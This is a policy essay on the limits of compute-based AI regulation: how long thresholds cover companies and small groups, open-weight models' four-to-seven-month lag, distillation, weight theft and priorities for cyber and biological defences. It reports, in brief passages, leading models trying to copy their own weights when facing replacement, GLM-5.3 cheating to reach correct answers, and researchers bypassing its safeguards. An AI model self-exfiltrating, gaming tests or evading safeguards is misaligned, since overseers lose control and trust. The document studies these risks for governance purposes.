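The simplest replacement for a compute threshold is a test of company size. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* has no compute threshold and would apply to any organisation that had spent at least $100 million over the previous year and put at least $5 million into one model. Unlike California's revenue test, a spending test can cover a well-funded start-up that has not yet sold anything. Better algorithms weaken both tests more slowly than they weaken a compute threshold, because leading companies tend to spend their savings on more research.

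A government could also require a licence to develop advanced AI. Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing may favour established companies and that compliance can become mere paperwork.

Rules based on what a model can do are closer to the danger, but regulators can apply them only once there is a model to test. By then, they can stop its release but not its training. Tests can also miss abilities that appear later with better tools or more run-time compute. Compute remains attractive because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas it may be surprised by what the finished model can do. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* includes among the criteria for revising SB 53 whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

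OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text. But models with nearly the same loss can differ in capability. According to figures from Kaplan reported by Radar Digital, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic would instead combine tests of capability, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

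Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regulating how companies use all their compute. Companies would regularly disclose how much they spent on serving customers, safety and research on more capable models, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The share going to research on more capable models would be capped. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they want governments to use to set up something more durable. Companies couldn't get around the cap by splitting work into smaller training runs, but they would have an incentive to relabel research as something else.

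California may move in several of these directions at once. In November 2026, its government published recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and before release, and emergency shutdown orders. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes a proposed power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. None of these powers is law yet, but unlike SB 53, they could stop a company from doing something dangerous.

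It seems best to use compute to flag large training runs in advance, use spending to identify the companies that need supervision, and run capability tests before a model is used or sold.

Legislatures may still be too slow to update compute thresholds. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature took a year to act on a report, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3 to 6 in that time. A law could lower the threshold automatically each year, but its drafters would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve, and each reduction would bring more small companies under the law.

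### Can a company escape?

Moving abroad is a better way for a company to escape one state's rules than those of a large market. A developer that moved to a country without AI laws would still need advanced chips, which American export rules can keep from that country, and would have to stop selling in Europe to escape the EU's rules. For a company that depends on customers around the world, obeying the rules would probably cost less.

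Companies can't easily get around these rules by using foreign subsidiaries or rented chips either. A parent company can't avoid the heavier duties in SB 53 by training its models in a subsidiary with no revenue, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. Renting chips abroad helps Chinese companies because export bans restrict where the chips go, but a training threshold applies to the developer, and moving a run to another country doesn't change how many operations it takes. Moving the run does make cheating harder to detect, since a foreign cloud provider may have no duty to answer a regulator's questions.

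Lobbying is a bigger threat. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. The federal government also revoked an executive order that had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Legal controls on companies can stop working as soon as the politics change, even if the technology does not.

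But AI companies sometimes support stricter rules. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Sacks says that Anthropic wrote the draft federal bill with the 10^25 line (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). Leading companies may sincerely want such rules, and they may also find them easier to bear than smaller competitors do. Incidents can evidently change a company's position quickly, but a strategy that needs a serious incident before each new law is dangerous.

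Companies supported by a rival state are the exception. American and European legislators can keep a Chinese developer out of their markets, but they can't stop it from training a model at home for Chinese users. If the Chinese government wants the model, compute controls stop working against the developer when they stop working against China.

### Which companies slip out first?

Without new laws, the rules will stop covering second-tier companies first. By the waiting-time formula, a firm with $100 million could afford today's billion-dollar capability after 1.1 to 1.6 years. By then, the training run might fall below the compute threshold, and the firm might also fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. Frontier developers are few, well known and rich, so rules based on size could cover them for as long as legislators want.

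Cloud providers will also remain easy to regulate, but they will learn less from their customers' orders. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 1,000 H100s for about 39 days, which may not stand out among a large provider's other orders.

New laws can't extend the window forever, because the number of companies to supervise keeps growing. In 3.3 to 4.9 years, the cost of a billion-dollar capability could fall to $1 million. Thousands of ordinary firms have that much money, and no regulator could test every model they trained. Most firms would still obey the law, but the few that didn't would be about as hard to find as a small group. If legislators act promptly, the window for a given capability might therefore last three to five years after the capability first appears at the frontier, instead of one or two.

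## Will small groups train a dangerous model or copy one?

A small group can get a dangerous model by training one or by copying someone else's. Almost no small group can train a model near today's frontier, and falling costs will take years to change that. To copy one, a group only has to wait until somebody publishes or leaks a comparable model, which in 2026 has taken about four to seven months. For most dangers, small groups will therefore copy models, and compute controls will affect them mainly by slowing the companies whose models they copy.

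### What 16 chips could train

MIRI's proposed treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. If a group bought that many, for about $500,000, and ran them for a year at 40% of their peak speed, it would get

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds = 2 × 10^23 operations.

That is a fiftieth of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. A single H100 would fall short of the threshold by a factor of about 800.

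Running the chips for longer doesn't help much. They would need 50 years to reach 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI expects that runs longer than about nine months are already uneconomic. A group that started later, with better chips and methods, would overtake one that had started early.

The waiting-time formula gives a wait of 2.2 to 3.6 years before better algorithms alone would let the 16 chips reach, with one year of training, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today. For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the wait is 3.5 to 5.7 years. Both waits will be longer if better algorithms mainly help large training runs.

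*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) was an early argument that small, dispersed and open-weight models would undermine rules based on compute. Kembery expected that by 2029 training a model equal to the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. The formula gives a similar date, with the cost of GPT-4 falling from $100 million to $40,000 in about five and a half years. But anyone who wanted such a model could have downloaded a better one years before 2029.

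Specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 are an exception. Sixteen H100s could repeat AlphaFold 2's training run in under six months. If a biological model of that size turned out to be dangerous, a group with half a million dollars and the right expertise could already train it.

### Pooling chips over the internet

A group without enough chips in one place might try to combine chips in many places. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* put the largest successful training run of this kind at about 0.1% of frontier scale.

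The figure matches the model in *Covenant-72B* (2026), which participants trained over ordinary internet connections. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, roughly a thousand times as many. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found a similar ratio for the largest earlier models trained over the internet.

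Later runs don't seem to have raised the figure. *Agora* (2026) describes a run that was open to the public and ended in June 2026 after 3 × 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s in one room could have done the same work in about eight weeks. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B, which has 100 billion weights, the largest model yet, but it was trained on only 48 A100s, which are older and weaker than H100s. Even 48 H100s would have needed more than nine months to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B, so Orion-100B probably holds the record for size but not for compute.

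The 0.1% figure also depends on what counts as the frontier. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and if the largest runs have since grown at the usual rate of about five times a year, the share is now nearer 0.02%. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, and Covenant-72B took about 0.5% of that number. By any of these measures, a frontier run still takes hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

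The compute gap between dispersed and frontier training runs may be shrinking. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) repeats an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that compute for dispersed runs grows 20-fold a year, four times as fast as at the frontier. At that pace, a thousandfold gap would close in five years. But growing quickly is much easier from a small base. In *Import AI 439* (2026), Clark drew on an Epoch AI review of more than 100 papers and thought that dispersed runs would probably never rival the largest centralised ones.

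These projects are also a poor guide to what a terrorist cell could do. Clark (2026) reports in *ImportAI 449* that about 20 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, each with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Even at the price of H100s, 160 chips would cost $5 million. The participants joined an open project with a harmless purpose, whereas a criminal group would have to recruit chip owners in secret or deceive them. Clark also judges that the resulting model is one people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

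*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that the hardware for a training run spread across small sites costs about $1.6 million at 10^24 operations but $3.8 billion at 10^26. A rich criminal organisation could afford the smaller run, but practically no non-state group could afford the larger one.

Ordinary phones and computers are an even less promising source of compute. They exchange data slowly and have little memory, so each contributes much less than its raw speed suggests. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Astral Codex Ten points out that even the Chinese government couldn't enlist that many in secret.

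The share of devices needed will fall as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year and the gains carried over fully to phones, then after five years training a model equal to today's best would take 0.02–0.04% of today's devices. A group would still have to hijack or borrow over a million machines and keep them working together for months. A group able to do that would have easier ways to get a model.

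### Skill and data

Text for training is easy to find. *Agora* used part of FineWeb, a public collection of 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Covenant-72B needed.

Skill is scarcer. Large training runs fail for many reasons, as DeepSeek found with Huawei's chips. A model trained only on internet text is also much less capable than a good assistant or hacker. Much of that ability comes from post-training, which requires well-designed tasks, reliable ways of grading the answers and people who know how to combine them.

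GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how much post-training can add. In a statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that it built the model on the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

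This makes training harder for a group that starts from nothing, because it would need more than chips and downloaded text. But a criminal organisation with good engineers could skip the enormous first stage of training by starting from a published base model, as Z.ai started from its own. Compute controls are much less likely to catch that kind of project than a full training run.

### What a copy costs

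Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training the most recent open-weight models at more than $100 million each. The developer pays that once, and everyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free.

They do need hardware to run the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 13 of them to hold a terabyte of weights, about the size of the top open-weight models. Thirteen H100s cost roughly $400,000 at mid-2025 prices. Compressed versions need fewer chips, usually with some loss of quality. Even MIRI's proposed treaty, which would forbid anyone to train a new GPT-4, would require monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s, so an unmonitored cluster could still run today's best open-weight models.

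Most users would rent instead. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cost of a long simulated cyberattack at the developers' advertised prices. One attempt would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, a group could make about 200 attempts with GLM-5.2.

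Smaller models can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top-end gaming chip matched the frontier models of six to twelve months earlier. That measurement is more than a year old, and it may overstate what the small models can do, because their developers can tune them to do well on standard tests. But if the lag is still about a year, a regulator would have to control gaming hardware to keep last year's frontier abilities from small groups.

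Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, fix a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this once the weights are public, and anyone can remove the model's refusals and run it on a private machine. Barnett notes that if only a few people had received the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but couldn't easily confirm that they had succeeded.

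### How long do small groups have to wait?

If small groups depend on published weights, compute controls stop working against them when an open-weight model catches up with the closed model that first had the dangerous capability. Several groups measured this lag in 2026. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. To measure the lag in hacking, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had the models attack simulated company networks. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* describes a study that measured the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities alone.

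| What was measured | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Edwards and Emberson) | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking tasks timed against experts (4o4 AI) | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

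It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up on cyber tasks, where it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But the average lag on the general index grew slightly, from three months to four. Both lags are far shorter than the 3.5 to 5.7 years that a group with 16 chips would have to wait to train a model of 10^26 operations itself.

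Claude Mythos Preview provided a test of these numbers. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs or techniques that use a software flaw to break in) from start to finish without human help. At first, Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. In July, Astral Codex Ten forecast that open-weight models would be as capable as Mythos in 6 to 12 months.

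Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had a strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Nathan Lambert, who generally defends open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 has reached that level (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

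There are reasons to doubt that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as close to Mythos Preview rather than level with it. On Barry's index, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been 6–7 months before, which suggests early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its test scores also need careful reading, because the security company Irregular saw it succeed in multistage attacks but also break instructions and cheat to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

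GLM-5.3 is probably about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, the skill that caused the alarm in April, but still behind it in cyber work generally. For that skill, the gap between the two models was about five months, and the forecast of 6 to 12 months from July was too long.

The two-week delay did little to make the model safer. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against the protected Claude models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 had refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

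### Will companies keep publishing weights?

Small groups get capable models for free only while someone else pays to train them and gives them away. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems, so persuading one company to stop wouldn't be enough. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was better at building exploits than GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese.

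Companies could still stop releasing open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten doubts that they would give models away if training one cost $10 billion, as it might by 2030, and thinks that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights much more effectively than Washington could. Plan A would ban training new open-weight models from 2030. A ban might again make small groups wait several years for capabilities that no published model already had, provided that nobody stole or leaked the weights. It would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

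Export controls also affect small groups, although those groups aren't the target. Most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that are short of chips. If the shortage keeps those companies six months behind American ones, everyone who relies on their weights is at least six months behind too. Unlimited sales of H200s to China could therefore help criminal groups get dangerous models sooner, even if those groups buy no chips themselves.

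### Distillation and theft

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model's developer doesn't have to rediscover everything the stronger model has learned, so it can reproduce some of the same ability with less compute. The stronger model's developer can't easily stop this, because every paying customer receives outputs.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official called distillation Washington's main explanation for why Chinese models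 have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one of several factors.

The second view seems more plausible. Chinese laboratories have strong researchers, and a model can't learn everything from another model's answers. But distillation can matter for small groups even if it doesn't explain most of the progress. If it saves a Chinese developer two months and the developer then publishes the weights, every small group also gets the capability two months earlier.

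A small group could distil a model itself, but it would need a base model, many outputs from the model it was copying and some of the engineering skill that other developers need. In most cases it would do better to wait for a company to publish a distilled model. Distilling its own might make sense if the group wanted a narrow skill that no open-weight developer had reason to teach its model.

A thief who copied the weights of a new closed model would not have to wait at all, and might have the model before the company released it to anyone. Barnett points out that developers routinely make many copies of the weights across many chips during training, and save earlier versions. All of these need protection, including from the company's own staff.

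Few small groups could break into a leading laboratory, and a state that managed it would have good reasons to keep the weights to itself. The larger danger from small groups is that somebody steals a model and publishes it, making it as widely available as GLM-5.3. One careless or angry person is enough to cause a leak, so nobody can forecast one from trends in costs or capabilities. The lag of four to seven months is therefore not a guaranteed minimum.

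### From the model's ability to the group's

A group that copies a model still needs the expertise to choose a target, recognise when the model is wrong, and do whatever the model can't do. How much of a barrier this is depends on the kind of harm.

Nearly all the work in a cyberattack happens on a computer, where AI agents can do much of it themselves. AISI's longest published test, an attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a stronger closed model until about step 11 and then stalled. Real, well-defended companies would have been harder to attack, because the simulated networks had no defenders who could respond and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

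The best closed models can already go further. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. The consultancy, which sells cyber defence, argues that the danger depends on the whole system, including the model's tools, the software that directs it and how far it can act alone. A small group that downloads a model still has to supply the rest of that system. Much of the necessary software is freely available, so this work probably delays a competent criminal gang by weeks and an incompetent one by much longer.

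AI can change what attackers do even if it helps with only part of an attack. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* points out that many organisations have been safe because skilled attackers were scarce. A software company with 50 employees could expect them to spend their time on richer targets. If a model does the steps that used to need an expert, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, the same people can attack many more targets, even if a human still directs each attack. On this view, small organisations lose their protection well before AI can run a whole attack alone.

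Events since GLM-5.3's release are harder to interpret. In early October, Lambert thought that little had changed in the month after the weights came out, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. By the end of October he was less sure. Researchers had disclosed so many critical flaws that people were talking of a "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had suspended withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

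Neither event shows how much small groups have gained. Defenders may have found a disclosed flaw first, and thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before GLM-5.3. Lambert also gives an example of the work that remains after a model finds a flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but an attacker would still have had to get the intended victims to visit the page. It's reasonable to conclude that the release sped up cyberattacks and repairs without causing a catastrophe in its first two months, though that is a short time to judge it by.

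Biology is different because a weapon has to exist outside the computer. Pan and Cheng (2025), two researchers on weapons proliferation, argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that a capable model on local hardware would be a perfect assistant for a non-state group seeking a weapon of mass destruction, since nobody could monitor what the group asked it. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 could shorten research by gathering public but hard-to-find information and putting it into terms a non-expert can follow.

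The usual objection is that information was never the main obstacle. People also need materials, equipment and tacit skill, the practical knowledge that scientists learn in the lab and rarely write down. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to Brookings' collection, argues that AI design tools become most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight, cross-border access to materials and the spread of tacit knowledge online. Kyle Chan, in the same collection, thinks AI could help with some of these obstacles by guiding a non-expert through finding materials and following procedures.

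*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, describes a randomised trial that tested the objection on 153 novices, who attempted a series of laboratory tasks over several weeks. Some could use leading AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

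This supports the objection, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. A model that scores well on written biology questions may be much less help to a novice in the lab. But the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because only about four people with AI and five without it finished. Models have also improved a great deal since then. A group that recruited one trained biologist would start with much of the tacit skill the novices lacked, so a model might help it more.

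This remaining barrier has little to do with compute controls, but it gives defenders more time against biological attacks by small groups than the four-to-seven-month lag suggests. Nobody knows how much more. The barrier could also matter less as models spread, because even a low success rate is dangerous if many more people try.

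## Which defences have to be ready first against each class?

The need for laboratory skill may delay a biological attack by a small group, but the delay only helps if somebody uses it to prepare. Defences can take weeks or years to put in place, and one that would stop a terrorist may be useless against an army. To decide what to build first, a government has to know who is likely to get past its compute controls and roughly when.

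### Measuring preparation against a deadline

Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps by which AI could cause harm. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Compute controls act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the last three.

One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff to get at secret files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, so that fewer of the emails arrive. It could train staff to recognise the emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It could also store false documents among the real ones, which would make the stolen files less useful to a foreign government that bought them.

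Societies have to forecast each risk, choose a response, put it in place, check that it works and then start again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can do this well. The work can be slow because people first have to agree that the risk is real, and institutions may lack the money or expertise to act. Societies took decades to act against smoking after most people understood its harms.

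Defences have to be ready before the end of Toner's adaptation buffer, which starts once defenders can clearly see a capability coming. If open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months and tests give a clear warning six months before the frontier model appears, defenders have 10 to 13 months. That would be too short for a defence that takes two years to build. Work on it would have to start 17 to 20 months before the frontier model appears.

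For biology, Toner thinks the buffer has already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, and in 2025 Toner considered this forecast clear enough to start acting on.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) turns the same idea into a test for releasing a model. The test compares the danger a release creates with the harm society can absorb. The danger depends on what the model can do, who might misuse it and in what setting. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable in three years, if defences have improved enough by then.

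Nobody has a reliable way to measure how much harm a society can absorb, though the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) said societies still had a narrow window to prepare while threats were comparatively limited. GLM-5.3 came out six months later, so the window to prepare for cyberattacks may already have closed.

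### An attacker's budget changes the threat

A great power and a criminal gang could use the same model and still pose different threats. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report on AI and cyberattacks, explains why running costs matter. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run again, so a defender can scan a thousand machines nearly as cheaply as one. The strongest AI models cost money every time they run, and they often do better if they run for longer. A defender using them has to pay to protect every possible way in, while an attacker can spend the whole budget on one.

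AISI estimates that one long attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, an organisation with 10,000 separate systems would pay $460,000 to test each once, while an attacker interested in only one of those systems could try it 100 times for $4,600. Withers expects this advantage to matter most for motivated, well-funded attackers, who can afford long runs of the best available model.

Poorer attackers benefit as older AI capabilities get cheaper. According to Withers, the cost of using a model at any fixed level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. Schneier argues in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that such models give average criminals an outsized advantage if they are faster than elite hackers or can attack many more targets at once, even if they are no better at hacking. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude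 to automate an entire attack, including decisions about which data to steal and how much money to demand.

Unreliable models are also more useful to attackers than to defenders, because a gang whose AI fails against nine companies can try a tenth, while a hospital whose automated defence disconnects the wrong machine may harm its own patients.

AI could give states more control over the timing of cyberattacks, which gangs have little use for. A sophisticated cyberattack can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, and Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI did the preparation, an army could disable a power grid on the day it needed to. In September 2025, Withers still described AI that could run a whole attack by itself as speculative. The following year, Booz Allen reported that a leading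 model had done so on a real network.

Withers thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far, but gives more space to how this could change because the consequences would be serious, not because the evidence for it is stronger. Small groups and great powers call for different preparations. Repairing well-known flaws would stop many cheap attacks by small groups. A power company that might face a great power also needs spare equipment and staff who can run the grid by hand.

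### Small groups

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish between discouraging an attack by threatening to punish the attacker and discouraging it by making it harder to carry out. Threats of punishment work poorly against small groups. In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian lists the difficulty of identifying attackers among the main risks, and Michael O'Hanlon points out that biological laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes arms control easier. Some terrorists also don't fear retaliation. Defences against small groups therefore have to work against people nobody has identified.

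In biology, the most promising place to stop an unknown attacker is the supply of materials. A group can learn from a model how to make a pathogen, but it may still have to order DNA. Suppliers can screen every order and check every customer's identity without knowing which customers are dangerous. However, an attacker can get around this by finding one supplier who doesn't check.

If an attack gets past screening, authorities need to detect the outbreak quickly and have protective equipment ready to distribute. Toner also suggests vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, and factories that can rapidly increase production. These measures work whoever caused the outbreak, and they would also help in a natural pandemic. Toner isn't a biosecurity expert and offers the list only as a sketch. It seems sensible to stockpile equipment before preparing treatments for particular diseases,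 since a good mask works even against a new pathogen.

In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to fix flaws quickly. When a software company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. This has typically taken them days or weeks, but Withers reports that the time is shrinking, and Schneier warns that defenders can no longer count on having it. Automatic fixes would help, but a faulty one can itself cause widespread disruption, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did in July 2024. Organisations therefore need a way to test fixes quickly and reverse the bad ones.

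The software industry is poorly prepared for a buffer of four to seven months. In 2007 the nonprofit MITRE named 13 "unforgivable" kinds of software flaw, which were well documented and easy to detect. Withers found in 2025 that most of them were still on MITRE's list of flaws that persistently rank among the 25 most dangerous. AI could speed up the repairs, but someone would still have to install them.

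Defenders have had one real test of an adaptation buffer. Anthropic gave key companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before similar models spread. *Monday AI Radar 21*, a newsletter on AI, carried a forecast that releasing the weights of Mythos in February would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The release of GLM-5.3 caused no known damage on that scale in its first two months. The early fixes may have helped, or the forecast may have been too high, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

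A head start also depends on whether stronger models find every flaw that weaker ones find, which Withers leaves open. Less skilled human researchers sometimes notice flaws that better ones miss. If the same is true of models, a company that has checked its software with the best closed model could still be vulnerable to an attacker using a weaker open-weight one, so defenders should probably run both.

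The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that open-weight models let defenders build local protections without depending on a central provider. For example, a small hospital could check its own systems without sending sensitive data to an AI company. This lowers the overall risk only if defenders adopt such tools faster than attackers do, and small hospitals are usually slow to adopt new technology.

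### Companies

Companies have addresses and assets, so the threat of punishment works much better on them. Governments can require audits and protection of model weights, make developers liable for harm, and set rules for releasing models. Bernardi and colleagues would not class most of these measures as adaptation, because they act on the creation and spread of a capability. The measures help determine how long a hospital has to prepare, but they don't make it any safer from a model that is already public.

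This is a good reason to secure weights first. A late audit is bad, but regulators can still order changes to a closed model, whereas nobody can recall a leaked one. Meta's original Llama model leaked online one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Withers notes that Anthropic has acknowledged that its systems can't yet withstand a determined effort by an advanced state. (In simulated tests, most leading models also sometimes tried to copy their own weights to an outside server when they were about to be modified or replaced. A security plan that considers only human thieves may therefore be incomplete.)

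Audits come next, because most developers still assess their own models while competing with each other. Withers reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say in their safety frameworks that competition could lead them to drop precautions they would otherwise consider justified. A legal duty on all developers would weaken that excuse. Withers wants Congress to give a government body the right to test frontier models or compel others to test them, since companies now give the US government access voluntarily.

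An audit also needs time. Google researchers improved language models' performance on a test of finding software flaws 20-fold by giving them standard coding tools and letting them correct their own mistakes. An auditor who tested the models without this help would have badly underestimated them. METR had only six days to test OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, and was still finding substantial room to improve the model's performance when the time ran out.

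Liability would give companies a reason to take care even where no specific rule applies. A developer that expected to pay for damage its model caused might hold the model back until its safeguards worked. But courts would first need a clear idea of what reasonable care means for an AI developer, and Withers recommends that the federal government clarify this.

One sign of how ready companies are is that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, more than a month before it published the model's safety documents. Google DeepMind's strongest models had also been publicly available for months before it published detailed tests of their hacking abilities. Withers doesn't think these decisions were necessarily wrong, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if people misuse it in unexpected ways. California's SB 53 would now require a transparency report when a model like Grok 4 is released, but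 the model still wouldn't have to pass a test.

### Great powers

A great power has its own laboratories and courts, so neither DNA screening nor a liability law will stop it. It also has cities, armed forces and an economy to protect, which gives it a reason to bargain.

Hardened infrastructure should come first, because a government can start on it without anyone's consent and much of it also protects against small groups. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and regular drills for restarting the electricity grid. Nuclear command systems deserve particular attention, because a state confident that its deterrent would survive has less reason to panic when a rival pulls ahead in AI. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney points out that a country can keep its command systems entirely disconnected from outside networks, and doubts that even an early superintelligence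 could disable every warhead.

Several researchers connected with the think tank RAND base strategies on this idea. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making AI companies and their suppliers resilient enough to ride out an attack, which would make attacking them less worthwhile. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In a separate analysis, RAND argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI overtake the winner later.

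Resilience doesn't help a government detect cheating by a rival, so any agreement also needs verification. That requires an inventory of chips, which hardly exists, since Epoch AI had matched only 15% of frontier AI chips to particular data centres. Intelligence agencies surely know more, but an agreement would need a far more complete count.

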